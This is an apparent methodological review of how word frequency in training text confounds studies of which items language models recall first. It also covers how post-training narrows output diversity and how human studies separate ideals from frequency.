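The bias is upward here because importance and frequency are positively correlated and both are associated with more recall. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* found this pattern in simulations. Importance ratings also contain errors, which bias the estimate downward. According to *Random measurement error*, when both variables contain errors, the estimated effect can be too large, too small or about right.

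### Correcting for the error

Errors-in-variables models estimate b while allowing for error in the counts. The simplest method is regression calibration, which divides the fitted slope by λ. It requires an estimate of the error variance, usually from repeated measurements. Nab and Groenwold give an example from a maternity clinic, where the reliability of a single blood pressure reading, estimated from four readings per woman, was 0.6. Correcting for this raised the estimated association with creatinine, a marker of kidney function, from 1.18 to 2.04 μmol/L for each 10 mmHg. The 95% interval also widened, from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

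Counts from several corpora can serve as repeated measurements of an item's frequency. But corpora that draw on the same web pages share some errors, and a synonym the researcher forgot will be missing from every count. The counts will then agree more closely than their accuracy warrants, and the estimate of λ will be too high.

Calibration also corrects only the slope, so errors in the counts remain. With the full slope b, the residual is u − be, so the item undercounted by a factor of three now has 0.5b of false salience instead of 0.4b. Only a better count can fix that, so it is worth checking the surface forms of any item with a large u by hand.

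Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the effects and the measurement error together. When there is only one measurement of each variable, they suggest assuming a reliability and repeating the analysis over a range of values. A recall study could then report how reliable the frequency counts must be for the analysis to find an effect of importance. This approach requires a much larger sample. To detect a partial correlation of 0.2 with 80% power, they needed about 200 observations when the confounder had no error, 400 at a reliability of 0.8, and 2,300 at 0.4. If each observation is a distinct world problem, it would be hard to reach even 400.

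### A straight line through a curve

Even with perfect counts, frequency effects remain in the residual if recall doesn't rise linearly with log frequency. For example, scores determined by frequency alone could rise slowly among rare items and quickly among common ones.

| Log10 count | Score | Straight-line prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
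| 5 | 1.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.50 | −0.25 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.50 | +0.50 |

The rarest and the most common items both look salient. If the curve flattened at the top instead, the items in the middle would.

Taking logarithms can itself make the relation between frequency and recall nonlinear. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* that the logarithm of a noisy frequency estimate is too low on average, even when the estimate itself is unbiased. This bias hardly matters for counts in the millions but could matter for prompt-conditioned counts with only a few matches.

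The remedy is to let the data determine the shape. Hopton and colleagues modelled reading times with generalised additive mixed models, which fit a smooth curve for each predictor. But a flexible curve needs many items. With only ten items, it could bend towards a single salient one and absorb its real u, which is the opposite error, over-control. A curve also gives no single slope to compare between models.

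### The wrong corpus or the wrong mixture

Changing the source of the frequencies can change which words stand out. Hopton and colleagues used mGPT, a multilingual language model, to calculate the pointwise mutual information between the context "The soup was seasoned with" and two possible next words, "salt" and "coriander". With frequencies from wordfreq, a library that pools several text sources, the values were almost equal, at 11.66 for salt and 11.52 for coriander. With frequencies estimated from mGPT itself, they were 16.67 for salt and 22.94 for coriander. A researcher using wordfreq would therefore conclude that the context favours both words about equally, while one using mGPT's own frequencies would conclude that it favours coriander far more.

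Word frequencies can be estimated from a model by sampling text from it and counting the words. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) used the model's own samples because ready-made word lists don't match the model. But direct counting requires many samples. Even ten million covered fewer than half the Finnish words that Hopton and colleagues needed. Using the model's probabilities for words it could have written, as well as those it did write, reduced the variance of the estimates by a factor of 10 to 13. For free recall, this frequency baseline has the same drawback as a neutral prompt, because it can also remove a learned priority.

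Even with the right corpus, frequency counts can be wrong if its parts are weighted incorrectly. Suppose the phrase "antibiotic resistance" appears 500,000 times in the corpus, 300,000 of them in medical papers, and the developer trained on those papers three times. The phrase then appeared 1.1 million times during training. If b is 0.5 and the other counts are right, undercounting by a factor of 2.2 adds 0.39 to the item's u. Researchers can count each part separately and weight it by the number of passes, if the developer has published that. Otherwise they can try several plausible weightings, but u may be positive under some and negative under others.

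### Items of several tokens

Researchers sometimes estimate salience directly from a model's token probabilities instead of sampling lists, so they have to combine the probabilities of each item's tokens. Suppose the model gives "poverty", a single token, a probability of 0.10. It gives "climate" a probability of 0.05, and then "change" a probability of 0.90. Multiplying gives "climate change" a probability of 0.045, less than half that of "poverty". But averaging the log probabilities over the tokens, a common way to compare answers of different lengths, gives it the equivalent of 0.21. "Change" is easy to predict after "climate" because the phrase is so common, so averaging makes the phrase seem more salient because it is frequent.

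Small choices about where an item ends can also affect its score. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case where the last token of "individualism" included the comma after it, so the word's score partly measured how likely a comma was.

Adding up the log probabilities avoids the problem with averages, but one item can also correspond to several token sequences. Hopton and colleagues got similar results when they counted only the standard split of each word into tokens, which took less computation. Counting items in sampled lists avoids these choices but is slow for rare items. If a model names an item in one out of every 1,000 lists, 10,000 lists will contain about ten mentions, with a margin of error of about six.

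### Items chosen because the model named them

Collecting a few hundred lists and looking up counts only for the problems that appear in them distorts the slope, because the analysis leaves out the items the model never names. In the following invented example, climate change and crime are 100 times as common as the other two problems, and b is 1 per log10 unit.

| Item | Score | u from all four items | u without soil erosion | u without soil erosion or crime |
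|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 3.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Crime | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | – |
| Antibiotic resistance | 1.5 | +1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Soil erosion | −1.5 | −1.5 | – | – |

Soil erosion has the lowest score, so it is the most likely to be missing from the lists. Without it, the slope falls from 1 to 0.25, and climate change seems much more salient than antibiotic resistance. Their true values of u are equal, so the whole apparent difference is a frequency effect. A smaller sample might miss crime as well. The slope would then be correct by luck, but frequency would seem to explain recall perfectly, because crime, which the model recalls less than its frequency predicts, would be missing from the data.

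*Reply to Garcia et al* (2015) makes a similar complaint in a dispute over whether a word's happiness depends on its frequency. It argues that the critics' word list was unsuitable for a regression on frequency because it left out rarer words in an uncontrolled way.

Researchers can prevent this by fixing the list of items before sampling, for example by taking it from a survey or an encyclopedia. They then have to handle items that the model never names. If an item is absent from 1,000 sampled lists, its true share is probably below 0.3%, but the exact share, and so the item's u, remains unknown. A list fixed in advance also reflects its compiler's view of what counts as a problem, and the model may name things that aren't on it.

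### Habits of one prompt

A prompt's wording can raise an item's u if it matches a common phrase that the baseline doesn't count, such as a headline that names one problem as the greatest threat to humanity. Besides testing u on held-out prompts, researchers can average it over paraphrases. If wording typically shifts an item's u by 0.6, averaging over nine prompts reduces the typical shift to 0.2, provided the shifts are independent. They wouldn't be independent if all nine prompts began "List the most important".

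Nishida and colleagues repeated their analysis of names with paraphrased questions written by GPT-4o and found largely the same patterns, although accuracy could change with the wording. Paraphrases are riskier in free recall. Changing "threats" to "problems" in a prompt slightly changes the question, so each version needs its own prompt-conditioned counts.

### Metaphor novelty and word frequency

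Research on metaphor shows how much of an apparent effect of meaning can come from word frequency. In "The arrested water shone and danced", for example, readers find "arrested" a fairly novel metaphor. Momen, Sitter and colleagues found that language models assign lower probabilities to words that people rate as more novel metaphors. Surprisal, the negative log probability, had a correlation of up to 0.42 with the ratings, with the highest value coming from the smallest version of GPT-2. Part of this correlation may come from how rare the words are, rather than from how unusual the metaphors are in context.

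In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tested whether word frequency was responsible for the link between surprisal and metaphor novelty. They used 15,155 metaphorical words with crowdsourced novelty ratings and eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They also tested the smallest model at 154 points in its training. They measured frequency with wordfreq and, separately, with counts of each word in the text the model had been trained on so far.

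Rarity predicted novelty better than surprisal did in every comparison, with rank correlations of 0.66 for wordfreq and 0.63 for the training counts. Surprisal predicted novelty best where it was most closely correlated with frequency. The paper reports only pairwise correlations, but we can use them to calculate the partial correlation of surprisal with novelty, controlling for training frequency.

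| Model | Surprisal and novelty | Surprisal and rarity | Surprisal and novelty, controlling for rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M after 128 training steps | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Pythia 70M, fully trained | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 12B, fully trained | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

After 128 steps, the small model had learned little more than which words are common, and its surprisal matched the novelty ratings better than at any later measurement. The 0.11 that remains for the fully trained model may also reflect frequency. If the training counts had a reliability of 0.85 as a measure of the relevant frequency, correcting for this would reduce the 0.11 to about zero. Such a reliability is quite possible, since the counts for "arrested" include both police reports and metaphors.

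*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) had already proposed that frequency is why larger models' surprisal matches human reading times less well. But surprisal isn't always a stand-in for frequency. In the Spanish reading study, surprisal had its smallest effect when the model saw only three previous words. Surprisal should be closest to plain frequency in that condition, so a leftover frequency effect should have been largest there. Researchers can use the same check on recall by testing whether an apparent effect of importance gets stronger as the baseline gets worse.

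Frequency also affects some behaviours much less than others. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested whether three older models made verbs and pronouns agree with hundreds of nouns. Frequency explained no more than 0.1% of the variation in performance, although some nouns were more than 10,000 times as common as others. The models still tended to do well on the same nouns, with significant positive correlations in 24 of 30 comparisons, which Yu and colleagues attribute to some other feature of the training text. Several models could therefore share a residual for climate change because of something in their training text other than the number of mentions, even if none of them has a learned priority.

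## How closely recall follows training text before and after post-training

A frequency baseline is most useful when a model's probabilities stay close to the statistics of its training text, and those of base models stay fairly close. Post-training can exaggerate frequency differences between items and can also favour items that are rare in ordinary text, so the same baseline may leave a much larger residual for an assistant than for its base model.

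### What predicts a base model's next word

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* measured how closely base models follow their training text at 1,418 points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and some were not transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The researchers recorded the log probability each model gave to about 78,000 words in web sentences that were absent from its training data. They predicted these log probabilities from each word's frequency in a corpus, its 5-gram probability (roughly, how often it follows the four words before it) and its similarity in meaning to the words before it.

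Early in training, frequency mattered most. When its effect peaked, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. Frequency's effect then fell and that of 5-gram probability rose, before both levelled off. The share of variance explained also fell, but after the first 128 training steps it stayed at or above half for every model.

At the end of training, the models still gave common words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities warranted, so a baseline that uses only prompt-conditioned counts could leave some of the effect of global frequency in the residual. "War" might then have a positive u just because it is common. Including both counts in the recall model would guard against this. In larger models, single-word frequency had a smaller effect and 5-gram probability a larger one, so global counts alone are probably a worse baseline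 for a large model than for a small one.

The results hardly changed when the researchers took n-gram counts from a corpus the model hadn't been trained on. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use a proxy corpus, but the finding covers tens of thousands of words together, so the count for one world problem could still be badly wrong.

These figures probably overstate how much frequency would explain in free recall. The words came from running text, where frequencies vary far more than they do among items in one category. Suppose a predictor explains half the variance among all words. If its standard deviation were half as large among world problems, with the same slope and scatter, it would explain 20%. The study also measured the probability of single words in the middle of sentences, whereas free recall means choosing between whole items at the start of a list.

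### Lists from people and from assistants

Verbal fluency tests, which involve listing as many words as possible that fit a rule, are closer to free recall. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025) compared 106 people, who each had a minute to list words beginning with F, with 34 models in 45 configurations. Each prompt included one person's age, education and number of correct words, with an instruction to answer as that person. Most of the models were assistants, so the results already include the effects of post-training.

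Every configuration that kept to the requested lengths produced far fewer distinct words than the people did. The table shows some of these configurations. Each row is based on about 1,790 answers. The last column is the correlation between a word's frequency and how often the group named it.

| Group | Distinct words | Words from only one participant | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
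| People | 476 | 201 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 226 | 73 | 0.54 |
| o3-mini | 193 | 58 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 158 | 40 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 128 | 38 | 0.03 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 110 | 32 | 0.35 |

The least varied configuration, Grok-4.1-fast with reasoning, used only 62 different words, each an average of about 29 times. Combining answers from different models still didn't produce as much variety as humans did, because the models' vocabularies overlapped so much. Ten assistants that all name climate change first are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent respondents who do so.

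Frequency seems to predict recall about as well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for people, and hardly at all for GPT-4o. But Qiu and colleagues took their frequencies from film subtitles rather than training text, and they studied how often a word was named, regardless of where it came in the list. They also excluded the most repetitive configurations, those with fewer than 100 distinct words, from the frequency analysis. The age at which people typically learn a word was a significant predictor for every model in the analysis, including GPT-4o, so other properties of common words could matter too.

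*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compares animal lists from 82 people with lists from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models played people in 30 occupations, at eight temperatures from 0 to 1, and wrote lists that were typically as long as the human ones. The researchers represented the lists as vectors and measured how far each new animal moved the list in meaning, how predictable the step sizes were, and how widely the animals were spread. On average, all three models took smaller and more regular steps than people and stayed within a narrower range of animals. No temperature matched people on all three measures, though some matched them on one.

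None of these measures involves word frequency or which animal came first. The study does suggest that similarity to earlier items strongly influences these models' lists, but researchers have to estimate the size of that influence separately for each model. In the lists Heineman and colleagues generated, Llama 2 Chat left a group of related animals sooner than people did, which is hard to reconcile with the smaller steps of the newer models.

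### How preference training sharpens the distribution

Developers often train assistants on human preferences. Raters score or compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes answers with a high predicted reward more likely. A penalty keeps the new model from moving too far from the base model.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that post-training makes answers less varied because raters prefer typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. To look for this tendency in ratings of model answers, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate scores for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The researchers then estimated how much helpfulness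 depended on the log probability per token that a base model gave to each answer. The weight on log probability was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

Both weights are clearly positive, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A well-organised answer may be both more helpful and more probable, so part of the weight may reflect a preference for helpfulness rather than for typical text.

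The effect on the model follows from a short derivation. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability for answer y to a given prompt, and Q(y) the answer's real quality. If raters also give weight α to typicality, the reward is

R(y) = Q(y) + α log p₀(y).

Training looks for the probabilities p(y) that maximise the average reward minus the penalty:

Σ p(y) R(y) − κ Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p₀(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p is from p₀, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, at the maximum R(y) − κ log [p(y) / p₀(y)] has the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

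p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/κ).

Substituting the formula for R(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ exp(Q(y)/κ), where γ = 1 + α/κ.

If raters have any preference for typical text, α is positive and γ is greater than 1. For two answers of equal quality, the quality terms cancel:

p(i) / p(j) = [p₀(i) / p₀(j)]^γ.

With γ = 2, odds of 4 to 1 between two items become 16 to 1. Among lists that open with either item, the share that open with the more likely one rises from 80% to 94%.

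The table applies the formula to four world problems with invented shares. It treats the first item as the whole answer and assumes raters consider all four equally good answers.

| First item | Base model | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 40% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| Poverty | 30% | 30.0% | 18.7% |
| War | 20% | 13.3% | 2.5% |
| Pandemics | 10% | 3.3% | 0.08% |
| Effective number of items | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

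The last row uses a measure from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two lists open with the same item. Its inverse is the number of equally likely items that would give the same chance. At γ = 5, this number is about 1.5. Pandemics would open about one list in 1,300, so a researcher who sampled 1,000 lists might never see it in first place.

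The estimate of 0.57 doesn't give the value of γ for any particular assistant. Zhang and colleagues measured log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. The effect also depends on κ and on the scale of the reward, and the formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

Sharpening by γ has the same effect on these shares as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, so it changes b and u but not their ratio. For the lists of F words, Qiu and colleagues ranked the words by how often each group named them and fitted a power law relating frequency to rank. The exponent was 0.89 for people and between 1.19 and 1.53 for the assistants. Sharpening multiplies this exponent by γ, so a base model as varied as those people would need a γ of only 1.3 to 1.7 to reach the assistants' values. Qiu and colleagues didn't compare the assistants with their base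 models, so this only illustrates the scale.

Differences in quality, as raters see it, instead add (Q(i) − Q(j))/κ to the log odds, so they can change u/b. Researchers can look for this by comparing an assistant with its base model. Suppose the assistant opens 48% of its lists with climate change, 27% with poverty, 12% with war and 13% with pandemics. The first three shares are in the ratio 16 to 9 to 4, as γ = 2 predicts from the base model in the table. On the same scale, pandemics should have a weight of 3%, so they come up 4.3 times as often as sharpening can explain. Raters may have preferred answers that opened with pandemics, or later training texts may have mentioned pandemics often. A shift towards values that the model treats as ideal would look the same.

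In free recall, the model's answer is a whole list, so the effect of preference training on the first item also depends on how the list continues. Suppose half of a base model's lists open with poverty and always continue in the same memorised order, while the other half open with war and continue in four equally likely ways. The memorised list then has a probability of 0.5, and each of the others has 0.125. If preference training squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, the memorised list's 0.25 compares with a total of 0.0625 for the other four, so 80% of the assistant's lists would open with poverty, up from 50% in the base model. Preference training could therefore increase the influence of familiar lists such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

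### Stated probabilities and corpus counts

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for several answers together with their probabilities. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, whereas the most typical response to a request for a distribution should resemble the distribution learned in pretraining. In their creative writing tests, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

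They also compared stated probabilities with text frequency by asking for the names of US states. Direct prompts repeatedly returned a few states, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead gave a probability for each state, the average over ten trials was close to the distribution of state names in RedPajama, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (zero would mean the distributions were identical). If the figure is in natural logarithms and the errors are similar across states, a typical state's probability was off by a factor of about 1.6. That error is small compared with how widely the frequencies of state names vary, but it could still put states with similar counts in the wrong order.

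The result suggests that an assistant can retain much more information about relative frequency than its first answers show. But it doesn't establish that the stated probabilities come from text frequency. Populous states probably get more mentions, so a model that based its probabilities on population might also have come close. Claude's training data are secret, so RedPajama is only a proxy, and raw counts for "Washington" and "Georgia" can include mentions of the city and the country. A stronger test would use items for which frequency and other plausible grounds would lead to different answers, such as a state that is often in the news despite having few residents.

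### Names and phrases that are rare in human text

Some of an assistant's most common answers do not seem to come from those its base model was already most likely to give to the same prompt. This suggests that post-training does more than sharpen the base distribution.

In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) had 13 models continue 500 English texts from the first 500 words of each. The phrase "testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the models' text and 7 times per million in the human corpus. "A testament to the" occurred 163 times per million in the models' text and never in the human corpus. The human corpus has only about a million words, so its rate is imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

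The phrase was rare or absent in text from the base models but appeared in text from several companies' assistants. All the models continued the same openings, so differences in subject can't explain the gap. The assistants were also told to continue in the same style, but it's hard to see why that instruction would produce this phrase. Milička and colleagues suggest that developers train assistants on text written by other assistants, which would spread such phrases from one model to the next. Sharpening may also contribute, because a phrase that is rare overall can still be fairly likely after words such as "stands as a", and the derivation depends only on its probability in context.

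Assistants also overuse certain names for characters. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. With an ordinary prompt, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its named characters on average. Elara and Elias recurred in all four languages. None of the models' most common English names was among the 100 most popular in US birth records. In French, Léo was the most common name in both the stories and the birth records, but it accounted for 16.6% of characters and only 0.7% of births.

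Birth records are a poor measure of how often a name appears in training text. Elara could be rare among babies but common in online fantasy stories, and the researchers didn't count the names in a training corpus. They do cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one recurring pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model.

In that case the pattern still comes from frequency, but in a very small part of the training text. Those 3,000 stories would barely change a count over trillions of tokens, so Elias would get a large positive u even if the model had no preference for the name. A world problem could get a residual in the same way if the example answers used in post-training repeatedly listed it first. For models with open data, researchers can count items in the post-training text separately and add that count to the recall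 model as a second predictor.

When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told each model not to use its 20 most common names, variety didn't return because other names became the new favourites, such as Hemlock for Gemma 3. In English, the share of characters with names found in the US records fell from 52% to 20%. A researcher who asks an assistant to leave out the obvious world problems may therefore get new stock answers, not necessarily the ones its base model would have ranked next.

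### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Repeated sampling should reveal a model's probabilities, but not everything the model has learned about a distribution. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw single answers from distributions specified in the prompt. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction without following the proportions. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

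When asked to describe the same kinds of distribution in one response, the model was almost exactly right. The researchers measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Over five tasks, the average error was 0.03 for descriptions and between 0.43 and 0.52 for samples, depending on which of eight sampling prompts they used. Raising the temperature couldn't solve the problem because, in some tasks, the most probable token led the next by about 14 in log probability. A 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting was 2.

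These descriptions were easy because the model could largely repeat numbers from the prompt. A test on 100 opinion survey questions is more informative about free recall, since the model had to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer each question as 100 different people, and the distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. The distance fell to 0.22 when they instead asked once for the distribution of answers. Pooling did badly partly because the individual answers hardly varied. In a smaller test with 50 calls for each combination of person and question, the answer was the same every time for 57% of the combinations.

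The researchers also compared three assistants with their base models. The table gives the distance between each model's samples and the requested distribution, averaged over five tasks.

| Model | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable samplers either. MEMOED's results for OLMo-7B show that a base model can give the same few foods for most cultures. Post-training still made sampling worse on average in all three model families, although the Llama assistant did better than its base model on one task, a 70/30 choice.

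A preference for typical text can't be the only cause. Mistral's developers describe this assistant as trained on example answers, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet its error more than doubled. In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on example answers, before any preference training. It then rose to 0.41 after that stage and to 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Further training alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same Qwen base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of only 0.17.

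Jang and colleagues also scaled the change that post-training makes to a model's weights. For Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. OLMo 2's first post-training stage showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the post-training update itself causes the loss of variety, because the prompt stayed the same and only the weights changed.

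Sharpening the requested distribution can't explain some sampling errors. In *Sample What You Say*, by Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), a small Qwen assistant was asked to simulate a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time, but it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Sharpening would have made heads even rarer, so the model was probably falling back on a habitual answer. GPT-4o showed a milder form of this habit when Jang and colleagues asked it for fair coin tosses, producing heads 85% of the time. The Qwen model could usually state the distributions it had been given, and the best change to prompts or decoding that Arabi and colleagues tried removed only 19% of its sampling error. Further training on the task reduced its probability of heads to 4.1%.

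Assistants can be more varied than people on some tasks. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small assistants with human answers to three social surveys and with human solutions to programming problems. On the surveys, three of the four typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On the programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than the human ones. Training on enough human answers moved the models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it. Assuming a γ above 1 for every assistant and task, or correcting for one without measuring it, would therefore be a mistake.

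### First answers, lists and stated probabilities

A single first answer is the least informative measure of recall, because it can make a tiny lead look like a priority. Suppose a base model names climate change first in 22% of lists and poverty first in 20%, and post-training sharpens these odds by raising their ratio to the power γ = 10. Climate change then comes first 2.6 times as often as poverty, and a single answer can't show that the two were almost level in the base model.

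Sampling the assistant repeatedly measures how strongly it favours each item in practice. This is the right measure for predicting what users will read, but it combines the effects of training-text frequency, sharpening and anything else post-training added. Sampling the base model with a comparable prompt helps separate these effects. If the base model favours one item over another by 1.1 to 1 and the assistant favours it by 2.6 to 1, most of the item's apparent priority appeared during post-training, and sharpening alone may account for it.

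Longer lists include items that rarely come first. In the earlier table with γ = 5, poverty opens only 18.7% of lists, but it should come second in 88% of those that open with climate change. The usual order would still be climate change, poverty, war and pandemics, as in the base model. List order can therefore preserve the ranking of items without showing how close they were. Memorised sequences and similarity between neighbouring items are also more likely to distort list order than a first answer.

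Stated probabilities may come closer to the distribution learned from text, but what they describe depends on the wording of the request. In the opinion test, GPT-4o estimated the public's answers, not its own. A model could correctly state that 30% of people would name the economy as the biggest problem while almost never naming it first in its own lists. Researchers who collect stated probabilities for world problems should specify which quantity they want and check it against the matching data: samples for the model's own choices, survey results for the public's choices, or corpus counts for the share of mentions in text.

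## Evidence that value and relevance affect recall beyond frequency

An item's value, meaning how good or important it is, may lead a model to name it more often than any frequency baseline predicts. A direct test holds frequency fixed and changes only the value. Psychologists ran such experiments on people before anyone adapted them for language models.

### Ideals and frequency in people

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Barsalou (1985) separated three possible reasons for this in *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*. Central tendency is an item's similarity to the category's average member. Frequency of instantiation is how often people encounter the item as a member of the category, so it corresponds to prompt-conditioned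 frequency rather than global frequency. Ideals are the qualities that best serve the category's purpose. The ideal food for a diet has no calories, although dieters mostly eat foods that have plenty.

According to *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), Barsalou's view is that the order of items can depend on ideals in one context and on central tendency in another. But judging how typical an item is differs from bringing it to mind.

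Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2020) studied recall itself in *What comes to mind?* According to Sivaprasad and colleagues, the study invented an activity called flubbing and assigned 1,200 people to six conditions. Each person saw 100 amounts of flubbing, in minutes, with a health grade for each. The amounts clustered around 45 minutes in three conditions and around both 35 and 75 in the other three. Within each set of three, one condition gave the best grades to amounts above 80 minutes, another to amounts below 20, and the third to 50. Participants then gave the first number of minutes that came to mind and estimated the average.

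When high amounts were ideal, the numbers that came to mind differed from the estimated averages by about 0.97 standard deviations of the individual differences (t = 16.55). When low amounts were ideal, the gap was 0.66 (t = 11.98). There was almost no gap when the ideal was in the middle (t = 0.085). These tests cover 945 people and leave out about a fifth of the participants.

The mathematical model that best fitted the answers was

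P(x) ∝ p(x) exp(V(x)),

where p(x) is how common an amount is and V(x) is its value. It beat models that simply added frequency and value or multiplied them directly. The formula has the same form as the Plackett–Luce probability of a first item, with a frequency slope of 1 and value in place of u, the residual salience. A rare amount can therefore come to mind often if its value is high enough, but an amount with a probability of zero never does.

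Bear and colleagues also asked about everyday quantities, such as how much television people watch. The average estimate was 3.38 hours a day, the ideal was 1.63, and the number that came to mind was 2.87. In the results that Sivaprasad and colleagues reprint, the number that came to mind was on the same side of the average as the ideal for 28 of 39 quantities. If each side were equally likely, a result this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

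The two sides may not be equally likely, because many of these quantities are skewed. Suppose ten people have 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 sugary drinks a week. The average is 4, but the most common number is 1. Someone who recalls the most common number will say 1, and if the ideal is 0, this looks like a pull towards the ideal. Skew of this kind would lower the answers, so it can't explain a pull towards an ideal that is above the average, as it is for hours of sleep and miles walked. The number that came to mind was above the average for six of the seven quantities with such an ideal. That is a small sample, but the flubbing experiment supports the same conclusion.

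### Everyday quantities and language models

Sivaprasad and colleagues put similar questions to language models. In separate conversations, they asked for the average amount of a quantity, the ideal amount and simply "the number", which they treated as a sample. If A is the average, I the ideal and S the sample, their measure of the shift is

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I).

The sign is +1 when the ideal is below the average and −1 when it is above, so α is positive whenever the sample lies on the same side of the average as the ideal. Dividing α by the distance between A and I gives α̂, which is 0 when the sample is at the average and 1 when it is at the ideal. For the human television answers, α is 0.51 hours and α̂ is 0.29, so the sample lies 29% of the way from the average to the ideal.

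The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4's samples fell on the ideal side for 24 of 36 quantities, with a p-value of 0.033. This p-value matches a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The samples themselves are a bigger problem. Of the 36, 32 lie between 2.4 and 6, whatever the unit. Here are five of the results:

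| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Sample | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in a day | 2,400 | 2,000 | 3.70 | 5.99 |
| Minutes on social media in a day | 144.10 | 30.00 | 3.05 | 1.24 |
| Percentage of students cheating on an exam | 67.30 | 0 | 3.35 | 0.95 |
| Hours of sleep in a night | 7.40 | 7.70 | 3.20 | −14.0 |
| Times cheating on a partner in a lifetime | 1.28 | 0 | 15.29 | −10.9 |

The answer of 3.7 calories a day counts in favour of the theory because it is below 2,400, even though nobody would consider it ideal. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for 19 of the 36 quantities, and for those any sample below the average counts as a success. A program that answered 3 to every question would have put 26 of the 36 answers on the ideal side of the average, two more than GPT-4 did. These results therefore give no evidence that ideals affected the samples.

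The paper's third version, from April 2025, fixes some of this. It adds a test of GPT-4 on 500 quantities from ten domains, averaging each answer over ten runs. After the researchers dropped 10 failed prompts and 46 quantities whose average and ideal were equal, 304 of the remaining 444 samples (68%) fell on the ideal side of the average. The reported p-value of 5.06 × 10⁻¹⁵ matches a two-sided test. In the version published that July, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) again conclude that samples combine a statistical norm with an ideal.

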